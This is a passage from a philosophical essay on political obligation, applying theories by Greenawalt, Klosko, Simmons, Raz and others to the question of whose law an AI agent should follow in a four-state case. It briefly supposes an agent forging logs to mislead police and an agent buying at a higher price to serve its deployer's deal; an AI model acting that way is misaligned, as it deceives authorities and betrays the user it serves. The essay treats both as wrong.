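Markie begins with a natural duty to do what is just and to promote justice. When a just law of our reasonably just government requires something of us, we act justly or promote justice by doing it. The law therefore gives us a prima facie moral duty to do it, which weightier considerations can override. But the argument seems to work equally well if we replace "our reasonably just government" with "a reasonably just government". The Norwegian would then have a duty to follow Denmark's just laws too.

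Markie thinks the second argument fails. If a just foreign government taxes its subjects, we do not act justly by sending it the same share of our income. He says we take part in the social practice that our own country's laws define, but not in the foreign one. He also considers a government that deliberately extends its laws to foreigners. If the United States declared that every French citizen in France must pay the American treasury $1,000 a year, Markie argues, the French would have no legal obligation to pay, because the declaration is not a valid rule of a legal system that exists in France, and even if it were valid, it would be unjust.

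Steinhoff replies that a treasury would be just as surprised to receive money from a citizen it had exempted from the tax. He also finds the appeal to a social practice circular, because Markie counts people as participants in a legal system if they have legal obligations under it. And states do impose legal obligations on foreigners, including millions of travellers and foreign residents. Some also claim universal jurisdiction, the power to punish certain crimes whoever commits them and wherever they happen. The American tax shows that a state cannot justly impose some laws on foreigners, but it cannot justly impose some laws on its own citizens either. France may require foreigners to get a visa before they enter, but Steinhoff thinks the United States acts unjustly when it requires its own citizens to get permission to visit certain countries.

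He compares laws to a mother's instructions. Your mother cannot make her instructions my mother's, but she can give an instruction to me. Suppose she is the first to reach a road accident and is the best person to organise help. If she tells one stranger to call an ambulance and another to put out warning signs, each has a new duty, no matter whose mother she is.

So Markie has not shown that we owe obedience to our own state in particular, but Steinhoff adds that Markie did not need to. The particularity problem affects theories that require us to obey any law that is not grossly unjust, because few people believe they owe that much to a foreign state whose laws happen to cover them. Markie's duty extends only to just laws. Almost by definition, a just law that applies to someone gives her a duty to comply, and this is as plausible for foreign laws as for domestic ones. The drawback is that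 this duty has little to do with what philosophers usually call political obligation, and Steinhoff is not sure that even an anarchist would have to reject it.

This problem is less serious for an AI agent, since nobody was trying to defend its special bond with a country. We can instead ask whether a state may justly extend a particular law to outsiders. D's ban on publishing the file is easier to justify this way than the American tax, because the French taxpayers have done nothing to anyone in America, while the file exposes a man whom D's law exists to protect. Universal jurisdiction is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it mostly covers acts such as torture, which are wrong whether or not French law forbids them. But C, which is also a decent country, allows people to publish files like this one.

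### Why no theory meets both demands

Maltais argues that philosophers want a theory of political obligation to satisfy both particularity and universality, and that these demands conflict. He divides universality into three requirements. The theory must give every resident a duty to support the state, the duty must cover everything the state requires to keep order on fair terms, and residents must share the duty so that nobody can use her bargaining power to get easier terms than others.

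Consent, fair play and membership can each explain why someone is tied to one state, but Maltais thinks each fails at least one of the other requirements. Consent does not bind people who never gave it, and a duty based on a sense of belonging does not bind residents who don't feel they belong. Fair play looks more promising, because nearly everyone benefits from services such as the control of infectious disease. Klosko's version assumes that people benefit unless they can show that they don't.

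Maltais tests fair play with a community that considers disease control an abhorrent interference with nature. The state can exempt the community if it is small, but if it includes a third of the population, an exemption would ruin public health for everyone else, so its members have to comply. They then have to comply because other people need them to, not because they owe something in return for a benefit. He concludes that fair play has to rely on a natural duty. Natural duty is the only one of the four theories that meets all three universal requirements and the only one that fails the particularity requirement, so he would relax that requirement.

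One objection is that a duty to one's own state becomes too unreliable if it can give way to the needs of foreigners. Maltais replies that Wellman's theory, which tries to keep the strong requirement, is unreliable in the same way. If a state refused to protect the poorest tenth of its people, its citizens might be justified in ignoring some of its orders to help them. Another objection is that the duty would demand too much. Maltais answers with the philosopher Garrett Cullity's argument that we help other people so that they can have lives with projects of their own, so it cannot be wrong to keep such a life for ourselves. He admits that this leaves open exactly how far we may favour ourselves and our compatriots.

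None of this shows that anyone must obey foreign laws. Maltais wants well-ordered countries to do more for people who live in poverty or under tyranny, which is different from asking Norwegians to follow Danish law in Oslo. But his argument does remove an obstacle, because a theory of the duty to obey may be sound even if it does not tie people exclusively to one state. Maltais also worries that powerful residents who could leave the political order at will would threaten to do so to get better terms. A company that can move its agent's computation abroad has the same kind of power, and it would gain nothing by moving if the agent owed the same duties to every just state.

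### What a tourist owes

Tourists are evidence that people can owe obedience to a country they do not belong to. Waldron describes a New Zealander visiting France who must drive on the right, pay the occupancy tax on his hotel room and answer questions from the gendarmes, even if he could refuse to answer them at home.

Waldron admits that this doesn't favour his own theory over its rivals. The tourist chose to enter France knowing that it admits visitors on condition that they obey its laws, so he may have consented to obey them. While there, he uses French roads and has the protection of the French police, so fairness may require him to cooperate. A natural duty to comply with just institutions would also explain the case.

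Tunick doubts that the tourist needs a duty to obey at all. The tourist must not steal, but only because stealing is wrong, and it would be wrong in an unjust country too. Driving on the right is merely a convention, and Tunick thinks the tourist's usual reason to follow it is to avoid a penalty. That reason seems too weak, because a tourist who drives on the left may kill somebody. But Tunick could accept this and still say the moral reason is the danger, not the French statute. The hotel tax is harder for him to explain, since evading it is wrong only because France imposed it.

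Foreigners who settle in a country raise a similar question. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that they implicitly agree to obey, because they know the state would not otherwise let them stay. He added that native citizens must owe at least as much, since the state has a duty to care for them. Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, rejects both arguments. People disagree about what attitude to the law morality requires, so a newcomer cannot know exactly what she has supposedly agreed to. And a state may make agreements with immigrants that it could not impose on citizens. For example, a country with too many doctors might admit a foreign doctor only if she agrees to work in a remote area, although forcing its own doctors to work there might violate their liberty.

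Greenawalt puts permanent residents on roughly the same footing as citizens but is more cautious about visitors. He says that if a country protects a visitor's belongings as it protects residents' belongings, she perhaps has a natural duty to obey at least the laws that protect other people's belongings.

All of this applies only if the visitor has entered the country. Someone who publishes a file about a resident of D from C has not applied for D's visa or used its roads, and D's police do not guard her belongings. She has not consented to D's laws or received the benefits that would make it unfair to ignore them. A developer that sells its agent to customers in D is different, because it relies on D's courts to enforce its contracts, but the four-state case does not mention any customers in D.

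Greenawalt says that a duty not to undermine just institutions may well reach our dealings with the governments of countries that we visit or "have other relations with", so it could apply even to people who stay at home. In a footnote, he suggests that a country's political arrangements might apply to us to the extent of those relations. What we owe would also depend on our position. A lifeguard and an ordinary beachgoer both have a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but their responsibilities differ. This would explain why, as Simmons noted, visitors do not owe military service.

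### The demands of a remote state

Simmons objects that if institutions can bind us without our acceptance, we must owe as much to just foreign institutions as to our own. Greenawalt replies that a duty to comply with just law might still exist. Citizenship or residence could affect what each state may demand, and some institutions, such as the family, may bind people who never chose them.

But Greenawalt does not think that a just state can create duties for anyone it likes. If a remote country passed a law requiring all foreigners above a certain income to contribute to its budget, he says they would have no duty to pay, even if the money would do good. They would still have no duty if they had already benefited by accident, for instance by paying less for the country's subsidised exports. Even people whom a foreign government deliberately helped during a drought would owe it at most some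 vague gratitude, and the government could not use its help to impose specific duties on them.

He thinks a demand creates a duty only if the person benefits and is in some sense a member of the community that the organisation mainly serves. The organisation must also have a duty to benefit her and depend on people like her complying. It must be proper to make the demand of such people whether or not they have agreed.

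An AI agent meets at most half of these conditions in D. D's privacy law will protect residents poorly if agents ignore it, and D may be entitled to impose the law on anyone who publishes facts about them. But the agent is not a member of D's community, and if it has no interests, D cannot have a duty to benefit it. The same is true in A, B and C, so on Greenawalt's account the agent has no duty to comply with any of the four states' laws simply because they are laws. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, objects that natural-duty theories ignore what people owe in return for benefits they have received. Greenawalt's version accounts for this debt, so it applies poorly to an entity that receives no benefits.

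Even members do not have to obey every law on every occasion. Greenawalt imagines Diana, a sober driver who wonders at four in the morning whether to exceed a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit. She believes any sober driver could safely do so at that time. Greenawalt thinks a duty to obey of even moderate strength doesn't cover every such case. It covers laws that serve the state's proper ends, such as security, justice and welfare, where people may reasonably think general compliance is necessary.

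### Breaking a rule and obstructing a court

An agent that belongs nowhere is an outsider in every state. As Tunick pointed out, Waldron's examples support only a duty not to obstruct just institutions, which is weaker than a duty to follow their rules.

If the agent publishes the file about the man in D, it breaks D's rule, but D's institutions can still handle the case. The man can complain, the police can investigate and a court can decide whether the publication was a crime. Now suppose that during the investigation, the user tells the agent to send the police forged logs showing that a different service compiled the file. If the agent does so, it stops those institutions from handling the case properly, because the police may charge the wrong company and the court may convict it.

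A developer could train an agent not to forge evidence, bribe officials or threaten witnesses without first working out whose law applies, because the duty is the same towards every just state. The duty would not protect a dictator's secret police. Other conduct is harder to classify as obstruction. Tunick notes that people may disagree about whether the French officials in the *Rainbow Warrior* case obstructed justice by withholding information or by seeking foreign pressure on New Zealand. It is equally unclear whether an agent obstructs D's police by declining to answer their questions.

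In the four-state case, the agent therefore does not violate its duty to any of the four legal systems by publishing the file once. It need not treat D's ban as binding or get B's licence itself, though B may require the servers' owner to have one. Afterwards it must not mislead or hinder D's authorities, and it should presumably obey a court order to remove the file.

This is not much comfort to the man in D, because anyone may have copied the file by the time a court rules. Greenawalt remarks of domestic law that when a law protects an important individual right, a single violation defeats the protection, and we might speak of a duty to that person not to violate the justified expectations the law has given him. The agent's developer might then owe it to the man, and not to D, to prevent publication. But while he can reasonably expect his neighbours to obey D's privacy law, he has less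 reason to expect the same of someone in C if he knows that C allows such files.

The verdict also changes when many copies of the agent receive similar requests. Greenawalt describes Peter, who wants to secretly discharge a substance into a river. Pollution is illegal, and the water stays clean because most people obey, so his discharge would do no harm. Greenawalt thinks it would still be wrong, partly because Peter would be taking an advantage that others give up. But he does not think Peter is inconsistent. Peter can hold that anyone in his position may pollute, because he knows that most people will not reason as he does.

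An AI agent cannot rely on this, because its copies reason in much the same way. The developer decides for all the copies at once, as with Wellman's duty of rescue, and together they could bring D's courts more cases than the courts can hear. That would obstruct the courts even if no copy lied to them. So a developer who expects many such requests has a reason to make the agent decline them, even though a single publication would not have violated the duty.

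### Too much or too little

If every just law binds everyone it is meant to cover, the view seems to demand too much, because an agent would have to follow the laws of every reasonably just country at once. In practice the burden would be smaller, since most laws are not meant to cover outsiders and some that are, like the imaginary American tax, are unjust. But the agent would have to know which laws are just, and Tunick points out that this is harder to establish than whether someone consented or whether a scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.

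Natural-duty theorists often avoid this difficulty by extending the duty to unjust laws as well. According to Greenawalt, they fear that citizens who try to obey only just laws will misjudge many just ones and disobey them. A citizen would then have to obey some bad laws at home, but an agent, to which every country is foreign, would have to obey the bad laws of every country, apart from the grossly unjust ones. Steinhoff finds such a duty to foreign states clearly implausible for people who do not live or travel there. The demanding version therefore has to either rely on the agent's judgment of which laws around the world are just or require it to obey many bad ones.

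If outsiders only have to avoid obstruction, the view requires too little of them. An agent might offer loans to people in France without giving them the information that French law requires. If it did not mislead the regulators or overload the courts, it would not have wronged France, or any other state, since it is not an insider anywhere. A human lender would at least have to obey the laws of the country where she lives. Tunick's point that some acts are wrong whatever the law says would still rule out fraud and theft, but it would not cover many rules on licences, disclosure and privacy. We most need to know whose law to follow on these matters because decent countries have different rules about them.

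Greenawalt's suggestion that institutions apply to us to the extent of our relations with them might avoid both problems. If the agent lends to people in France, it would have to follow French lending law for those loans, much as a tourist pays the hotel tax for the nights he stays. It would not have to follow French law in its dealings with anyone else. This is more sensible than either extreme, but it means a just state can ask for more than non-obstruction only if the agent has the right kind of relation to it. In the four-state case, the agent's only relation to D is that it has been asked to publish a file about one man who lives there, and Greenawalt does not say whether that is enough.

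## The view that an agent inherits the legal duties of those it serves

Greenawalt thinks that what an outsider owes a state depends on her relations with it. Several older theories say that anyone, not only an outsider, owes obedience to a particular state because of her relations with it, such as having made it a promise or received a benefit from it. These theories therefore meet the particularity requirement easily. An AI agent has no obvious relation of this kind with any state, but the people it works for do, and perhaps the agent should stay within the laws that bind them.

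### Four ties to one state

A woman who swears allegiance to Norway owes Norway obedience because she promised it to that state. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, notes that someone who agrees to join a political community, as John Locke imagined, accepts whatever it legitimately decides, including laws that do nothing for her. But few people have consented, and consent that a developer has trained into an AI agent does not count. A company could promise state B that its agent will obey B's laws, but the company, not the agent, would have made that promise.

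According to the theory of fair play, people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share of the work. If Alice eats at her neighbours' potluck supper, she should bring a dish. Alice could have stayed at home, but nobody can decline the protection of an army. Klosko argues that people can owe a share even for benefits they did not choose, if the benefit is worth what they must contribute, they need it for a satisfactory life, and the scheme divides benefits and burdens fairly. The Norwegian owes her share to other Norwegians, because their taxes and military service protect her. An AI agent meets the second condition only if it has a life that can go well or badly.

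The argument from gratitude requires only a benefactor. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because Athens raised and educated him. Most people grew up in one country, so any gratitude is usually owed to one state, although it is less clear why they should show it by obeying that state's laws. The closest thing an AI agent has to an upbringing is its training, so its gratitude would be owed to its developer's state. But the developer trained it in order to sell it, and training does not benefit something that has no interests.

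Membership theories, such as Dworkin's, compare citizens to relatives, who have duties to each other although they did not choose their family. On this view, a Norwegian should obey Norwegian law because she is Norwegian, whether or not she has promised to obey it or benefited from it. No country counts AI agents among its members today, but that could change.

### Whether an AI system could be a member of society

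Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle qualify for full membership of society even if it felt nothing. They take their standard from Rawls's later work, in which the full and equal members of society are those who have two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

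Acting from fair terms requires following them even when breaking them would benefit the agent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls's concern was reliability, because a society is unstable if its members will defect as soon as they become powerful enough. Researchers could test an AI system for this by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and checking whether it sticks to the same principles. The second power is the capacity for a conception of the good, which need not be about feelings. An artist, for example, may devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy. Critics will say that nothing can be good or bad for a system that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this depends on a disputed theory of welfare, and that Rawls wanted to keep such disputes out of the question of who counts as a citizen.

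Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems have either power. The systems reason well about ethics but behave inconsistently, and they cannot yet pursue a conception of the good over anything like a human life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that the powers will appear by themselves, so developers would probably have to build them in.

If a developer did so, the agent would have claims of its own that institutions must treat justly. It could be an insider in Waldron's sense, and it might also owe something under fair play. But the moral powers would not determine which society it belonged to. A Norwegian and a Dane both have them, and they belong to different societies because of where they were born or live. An artificial person would qualify for citizenship in general but still face the particularity problem when it had to apply to a particular country.

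The agent's ability to copy itself would make the application harder to judge. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an artificial person could split into many duplicates and merge them again, so it is unclear how many votes it should have. The duplicates could also run in different countries, whereas Rawls assumed that the people who need rules of justice live together in one territory. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share a constitution or live under separate ones. Under separate constitutions, an agent would have a law of its own, distinct from the laws of A, B, C and D.

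### Klosko's argument for fair play

In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (1994) argues that natural duties cannot explain even a citizen's obligation to her own state without help from the principle of fair play. This is a difficulty for anyone who returns to natural duties because they do not depend on belonging to a country, which current agents do not.

Natural duties usually do not require great sacrifice. In two examples that Klosko gives in 2020, a passer-by must save a drowning man even if it ruins her shoes, but nobody has to enter a burning building that may collapse at any minute. States collect heavy taxes and sometimes send citizens to war. If the duty to comply with just institutions applies only when the burden is light, it cannot support these demands. If it also applies when the burden is heavy, something must justify that burden, and Klosko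 thinks only the essential benefits that a state provides can do so. He uses Rawls's own method of asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society. He argues that they would accept heavy burdens for the state that keeps them safe, but not for just states in general. Those who receive the benefits then owe the duty to those who provide them, which makes it a duty of fair play and not a natural duty.

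Simmons and two other philosophers, John Horton and Leslie Green, argue that Klosko has misdescribed his own examples. They argue that people badly need defence and public order, so any duty to help provide them would be a natural duty to meet that need, not a debt for benefits received. Klosko replies by comparing three people. Anne's country's army protects her, Ben lives outside the area it protects, and another country's army protects Carl. If the duty were only to help provide people with defence, Ben would owe Anne's country as much as Anne does. Klosko finds it obvious that Ben owes less, and that Carl should contribute to the army that protects him.

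This is good evidence that benefits matter, but it does not refute Waldron, who also thinks Anne owes her country more than Ben does, because she is an insider and he is not. Klosko objects, much as Simmons did, that living side by side picks out the wrong people. A man in El Paso has far more to do with the people of Juárez, just across the Mexican border, than with the people of Bangor, Maine. Luo answers this objection for people by interpreting nearness in legal terms, but that answer does not work for AI agents.

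Klosko accepts some role for natural duties. In 2004 he combined fair play with a duty of mutual aid, because the benefits a citizen receives cannot explain why she should pay for services that help only other people, such as the care of orphans. An AI agent that receives no benefits would have only the duty of mutual aid, which does not tie it to any state.

But fair play may still apply to the agent's user. In another of Klosko's examples, a community keeps its air clean by fitting catalytic converters to its cars and driving less. Adam enjoys the air but does neither. Although his pollution is too slight for anyone to notice, he, rather than his car, is taking advantage of his neighbours. Likewise, if Adam told an AI agent to forge his emissions certificate, he would be the one taking advantage of them, and an agent that refused would be holding him to a duty he already had.

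### The derivative version

This suggests a derivative version of the relationship theories. The agent has no country of its own, but its developer, deployer and user do, and it should do nothing that they could not lawfully do. The deployer is the company that puts the agent into service, and may also be its developer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the countries of the developer and deployer among the possible sources of an agent's law.

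The derivative version fills a gap in O'Keefe's fictional test by placing the imagined human where the principal is. It also does not require the agent to have moral duties of its own, because the duties belong to the people it serves, who plainly have them.

The rule needs two refinements. First, it should restrict what an agent may do but not grant it permissions, since a user's driving licence does not entitle her agent to drive. Second, it should cover what principals may do *through an AI agent*. If country C requires AI agents to identify themselves as AI, a user there may write her own letters without such a notice, but her agent should include one in letters it writes for her.

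The answer in the four-state case can depend on which of the three principals' legal duties the agent inherits. If it inherits the developer's, it may publish the file, because publication is lawful in A. It could also publish the file for a user living in D, where asking it to do so would be a crime. And if A made it a crime to insult its king, the agent would have to refuse to write jokes about him for users in every country. The developer version therefore gives the law of the developer's country too much weight relative to the law of the user's.

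If the deployer's law counts, the verdict depends on who runs the agent, which the original example doesn't specify. If the developer in A runs it on servers rented in B, the agent may publish, as before. If a company based in B runs it on its own servers and sells access, the agent must have B's licence or refuse. This version of the view is easy to apply to a small local company but much harder to apply to a large one, which may have subsidiaries in all four states.

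Under the user version, the agent may publish because the user lives in C and C allows it, and no licence is needed. This is the most attractive of the three versions, since it treats the user's agent like a human researcher she might have hired in C. It also best fits the principle of fair play. If C had a privacy law that other residents obeyed even when this was a burden, the user would be taking advantage of them by having an agent break it for her.

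On none of the three versions does D's ban prevent publication.

### What a human agent owes

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, seems to support the derivative version. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an American legal encyclopedia for the rule that an agent generally has authority to do only what the principal may lawfully do. For example, an employer cannot authorise an employee to commit fraud, because the employer has no right to commit it.

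But a human agent also has her own duty to obey the law. She need not follow an instruction that would expose her to legal penalties, a court will not enforce her promise to do something unlawful, and she is liable for her unlawful acts even if her principal ordered them. Suppose the user in C hires a private detective who lives in D to publish the file. The user may publish it herself, but the detective would be committing a crime. He should refuse, and if he publishes the file, the fact that his client lives in C is no defense.

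The derivative version keeps the limit on the principal's authority but leaves out the detective's own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think this omission matters because agency law developed on the assumption that agents had such a duty, which helped stop principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. They propose law-following AI, which would give agents a duty of their own. But the detective's duty comes from D's law because he lives there. To give an AI agent the same protection against bad orders, we would first have to know which state's law applied to it directly, a question the derivative version was meant to avoid.

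A defender could reply that the agent should count as a local employee of the user, so that both limits come from C. This works well for most tasks, such as helping the user with her taxes or a letter to her landlord. For the file, however, it matters that the user could have hired someone in D, who would have had to refuse. The reply assumes that the assistant is in C, which is the location that suits the user for this task.

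There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on agency law. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the leading American statement of that law, under which an agency relationship exists only if both the principal and the agent agree to it. If an AI agent cannot consent to obey a state, it presumably cannot consent to serve a user either, so agency law can be no more than an analogy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that proposals of this kind rely on the common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and neglect civil, religious and customary law. An agent with users worldwide would be taking its rule about whose law to follow from one family of legal systems. This objection is weaker if other traditions also stop people from doing through someone else what they may not do themselves, but they may not all draw the line in the same place.

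Some agents may have no principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers agents set up to act on their own behalf and agents that have outlived their owners. They have nobody's duties to inherit, which could mean that no law limits them. The paper proposes a registry that would turn away any agent without a clear owner. An agent that later lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and other systems in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. An agent without a principal could therefore do very little, which seems the right result, but it depends on enough systems joining.

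### Principals in different states

A version of this view that counts only the user's duties and ignores those of the other principals is incomplete, because an agent can also wrong its own user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

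The user version does not forbid the purchase, because the user may lawfully pay $450 and the deployer is the one doing wrong. Applying the deployer's law would help if it prohibited such deals. But if the deployer is in a country that allows them, the user would lose the protection that her own country gives her against local shops and brokers.

The agent could instead do only what *every* principal could lawfully do. This prevents a user from escaping her own law by choosing a foreign agent, but it brings back the problem of A's king, since a joke that is lawful for the user might be a crime for the developer. It also makes the agent's limits depend on who has joined the conversation. If the user in C is working with a colleague who lives in D, the agent must refuse to publish the file, but it may publish it later that day if the colleague leaves the project. A human team might behave the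 same way, but the man in the file would hardly see why his privacy should depend on who is on the team.

Agents also pass work to other agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that agency law has rules about when a human agent may delegate to a sub-agent. If an AI agent passes work to a second one whose deployer is in a fifth state, the second agent has a new principal and perhaps a new law to follow. A user who asked for one simple task might never learn how many countries' rules had affected the work.

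### Choosing a lenient state

People can also choose where an agent's principals are located. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries they seldom visit because the rules there are easier. An AI company could likewise set up in a state without privacy laws, and under the developer or deployer version its agent could then ignore other countries' privacy laws. Moving is harder for users, but they may not have to, since someone in D who wanted the file published could ask a friend in C to give the instruction.

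O'Keefe and colleagues warn that criminals would want AI henchmen, which could work remotely across jurisdictional lines and hide their tracks. For simplicity, they set their two imagined crimes, an extortion and an assassination, entirely within the jurisdiction of the United States. Across borders, the derivative version creates a different danger. Someone who wanted to do what his own country forbids could use a law-following agent instead of a henchman, if he could find a principal in a state that allows it.

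Official registration would give each AI agent one state to supervise it, though that state might not be strict. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests treating AI agents like Spanish investment funds. These funds are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, people can sue them, and they cannot operate until the national securities regulator approves them. An agent's developer would choose where to apply, and a country that wanted the business could make approval easy.

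Fair play provides a better answer than registration because it bases what a company owes on where it receives benefits. If its engineers went to A's schools and its contracts depend on A's courts, the company still owes its share to the people of A, even if it is registered at a postbox abroad. This deals with sham moves but not real ones. A company that moves its staff and offices to C receives C's benefits and owes obedience there. C is a reasonably just state that allows files like this one, so the company has done nothing unfair to its new neighbours by publishing them.

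### People who share no state with a principal

The man in D has no tie to anyone whose law the agent inherits. He cannot vote in A or C, so members of C's parliament can weaken its privacy law without worrying about losing his support. The principle of fair play does not help him either, because under it the user in C owes her share to the people whose efforts benefit her, and he is not one of them.

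Klosko allows for obligations across borders, but only in unusual circumstances. If France supplied Belgians with something they could not live without, the Belgians would owe the French a contribution. He considers whether New Zealand broke such an obligation in the 1980s, when it closed its harbours to ships carrying nuclear weapons while the Western allies were protecting it. It did so only if New Zealanders could not have survived without that protection, and Klosko doubts that anyone could show this. D does much less for the user in C than the allies did for New Zealand, so on his account she does not owe D obedience.

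A fair reply is that the man was never safe from publishers in C. The human researcher could always have compiled the file there, and most people would not say that she had to follow D's law while working in C. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to hold her agent to a higher standard. But the researcher's time is expensive, and few people would pay her to look into a stranger. An agent could do it for almost nothing, for anyone in C who was curious or angry. C may have managed without a privacy law because compiling such files was hard work. If so, its law is a poor guide to what an agent should do now.

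The user also has duties that do not come from C's laws. Klosko accepts that everyone has a natural duty not to harm others, wherever they live, and this duty covers the man in D. So if the file would help someone stalk him, she should not publish it, even though C allows it.

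## The view that there is no general duty, only reasons to follow particular laws

The user in C has a duty not to help a stalker, whatever the law says. Philosophers who reject a general duty to obey the law think most reasons for following particular laws are like this, because they depend on what each law does for people. If they are right, we can ask which laws protect the people an AI agent affects instead of looking for the state it should obey.

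### What remains without a general duty

Simmons came to this view by rejecting the theories of political obligation one at a time. Against gratitude, for example, Simmons argues that someone who does us an unrequested favour cannot name her own reward, as a state does when it demands obedience in return for its services. Against membership theories, he points out that a man might have thought of himself above all as a citizen of the Third Reich, but this gave him no duty to reveal where Jews were hiding. His 1979 book concludes that "political theory cannot offer a convincing general account of our political bonds", in a passage quoted by Senor (1987), in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*

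Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but nobody has to buy its policies. Similarly, he thinks a just state has no right to a person's obedience unless her dealings with it have created that right, or she can fulfil some other duty only by becoming a member. Simmons rejects Kant's argument that neighbours must accept a common authority. He replies that a state can protect its willing members without making everyone join, so someone who respects her neighbours' rights does not injure them by staying out.

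Philosophers call this position philosophical anarchism, though it is less radical than the name suggests. Simmons denies that we should start from a presumption in favour of obedience, but he does not want to abolish the state, and he thinks it would be wrong to undermine the useful work that decent states do. Klosko, who defends political obligation, reports that denying a duty to obey in the traditional sense may now be the dominant position among philosophers who write about it.

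People would still have good reasons to comply with most laws most of the time. The state forbids murder, but murder is also wrong, as the Pomona College notes point out. Simmons says that the duty not to harm others binds members of legitimate states, residents of illegitimate ones and people "associated with no state at all". An AI agent fits the last description. Someone may also have reason to follow a rule because she promised to, or because other people have made plans that depend on it. If a government has budgeted for a woman's taxes because she has always paid them, she has some reason to keep paying.

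Senor doubts that such reasons can replace a duty to obey. He imagines Jane, an anarchist who avoids her government's services where she can and refuses to pay tax. Her refusal upsets other people's plans, but Edmund Gettier also upset many philosophers' plans when he refuted the standard definition of knowledge in a short paper in the 1960s, and he did nothing wrong. If Jane sincerely believes that she owes the state nothing, Senor thinks paying tax is too much to ask of her just to spare others some inconvenience. This is a serious objection where a law mainly shares out burdens. It matters less for AI agents than for citizens, because an agent owes no tax, although it might help Jane hide her income.

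Senor also argues that if states have no right to obedience, they act unjustly when they jail people like Jane, so a duty to support just institutions cannot apply to those states. Simmons later answered that a state may do whatever anyone may do. Even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, he says, because anyone may stop a rapist. Senor had already objected that, on this view, if he stole a car, the police, vigilantes and the Boy Scouts would all have an equal right to punish him. Simmons could reply that a court with fair procedures is much less likely than vigilantes to punish the wrong person. That would also give an AI agent a reason not to hinder D's courts, whether or not D has a right to its obedience.

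### Raz's view of authority

Raz (1985) explains in more detail than Simmons when a law makes a moral difference. In *The Obligation to Obey*, he says he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrains from murder out of respect for the law. But other laws give people reasons to act that they would not otherwise have.

In one of Raz's examples, he uses tools at work that could injure passers-by. He ought to follow the government's safety rules because the experts who wrote them understand the dangers better than he does. In another, so many people have barbecues in a beautiful part of the countryside that one more makes no difference to the damage. Once the government bans them, he has a reason to stop, because other people will probably stop too and the damage may end. He also imagines that he opposes nuclear power and could block the road to a building site. Doing so might encourage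 others to break the law whenever they want to force a policy change, which would make it harder for a reasonably just government to do its work.

Raz thinks the law has authority over him in the tools and barbecue cases, so he should obey it rather than rely on his own assessment. Himma (2007), in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, summarises Raz's general test, the normal justification thesis. Someone has legitimate authority over us to the extent that following her directives makes us more likely to do what we have reason to do. Himma rejects the test because knowing better than other people does not give you a right to order them about. This objection is weaker when the orders are given to an AI agent with no life of its own to run, although they may also restrict its user.

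Authority of this kind varies from person to person. If Raz were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him on the safety of medicines, even if it had authority over nearly everyone else. This authority can also lapse: a law against polluting a river gives a farmer a reason to stop if other farmers stop too, but if the others have all forgotten the law ten years later, her compliance does the river no good. Not every breach of the law weakens the government, since many broken contracts, for example, affect only one private individual.

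Raz allows that people who identify with their country may have a wider duty to obey its laws. He compares this to friendship, which creates duties of loyalty even though nobody has to make friends. But people have no duty to identify with a country, and many do not. An AI agent that belongs to no country has even less reason to identify with one.

### Why the agent needs no home state

If there is no general duty to obey the law, no state has a standing claim to the agent's obedience, and a theory of the agent's duties does not have to meet the particularity requirement.

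Raz's examples are about people and their own governments, but his reasoning seems to work across borders. If Norway's experts understand a dangerous tool better than anyone else, a Danish worker in Copenhagen who follows Norway's safety rules is less likely to injure somebody. She has no similar reason to obey a Norwegian ban on barbecues at home, because skipping a barbecue in Denmark does nothing for the Norwegian countryside. Her nationality doesn't matter in either case. Raz says explicitly that the reason not to undermine a useful government can apply to outsiders who are not subject to its authority.

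Klosko thinks that philosophical anarchism makes little practical difference for citizens. If most laws of a legitimate state serve justifiable purposes, someone who assesses them one at a time will find moral reasons to follow nearly all of them, and so will behave much like someone who believes in a general duty. For an AI agent that acts in several countries, assessing each law may not settle what to do. D's ban on publishing the file and C's decision to allow publication both serve justifiable purposes, so the agent could approve of both laws and still not know whether to publish.

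### The four-state case, law by law

A and C permit publication, but that is not a reason to publish the file. The user may have her own reason, for example if the man has taken deposits from several families for building work he never did. The developer may also have promised customers that the agent would do this kind of research, but a promise to one person does not make it acceptable to injure another.

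Whether the agent should get B's licence depends on what the licence is for. If an inspector in B checks each file for mistakes and for details that could put someone in danger, the inspector may notice dangers that the agent misses, so by Raz's test the agent should apply. The check would protect the man in D even though he has never been to B. If the licence is only a fee that pays for B's publishing office, the servers' owner should probably pay it, since it does business in B, but the fee doesn't affect whether the file is safe to publish. If the office stopped checking applications years ago and publishers no longer apply, the only remaining reason to apply might be that the developer promised, in its contract with the servers' owner, to follow B's rules.

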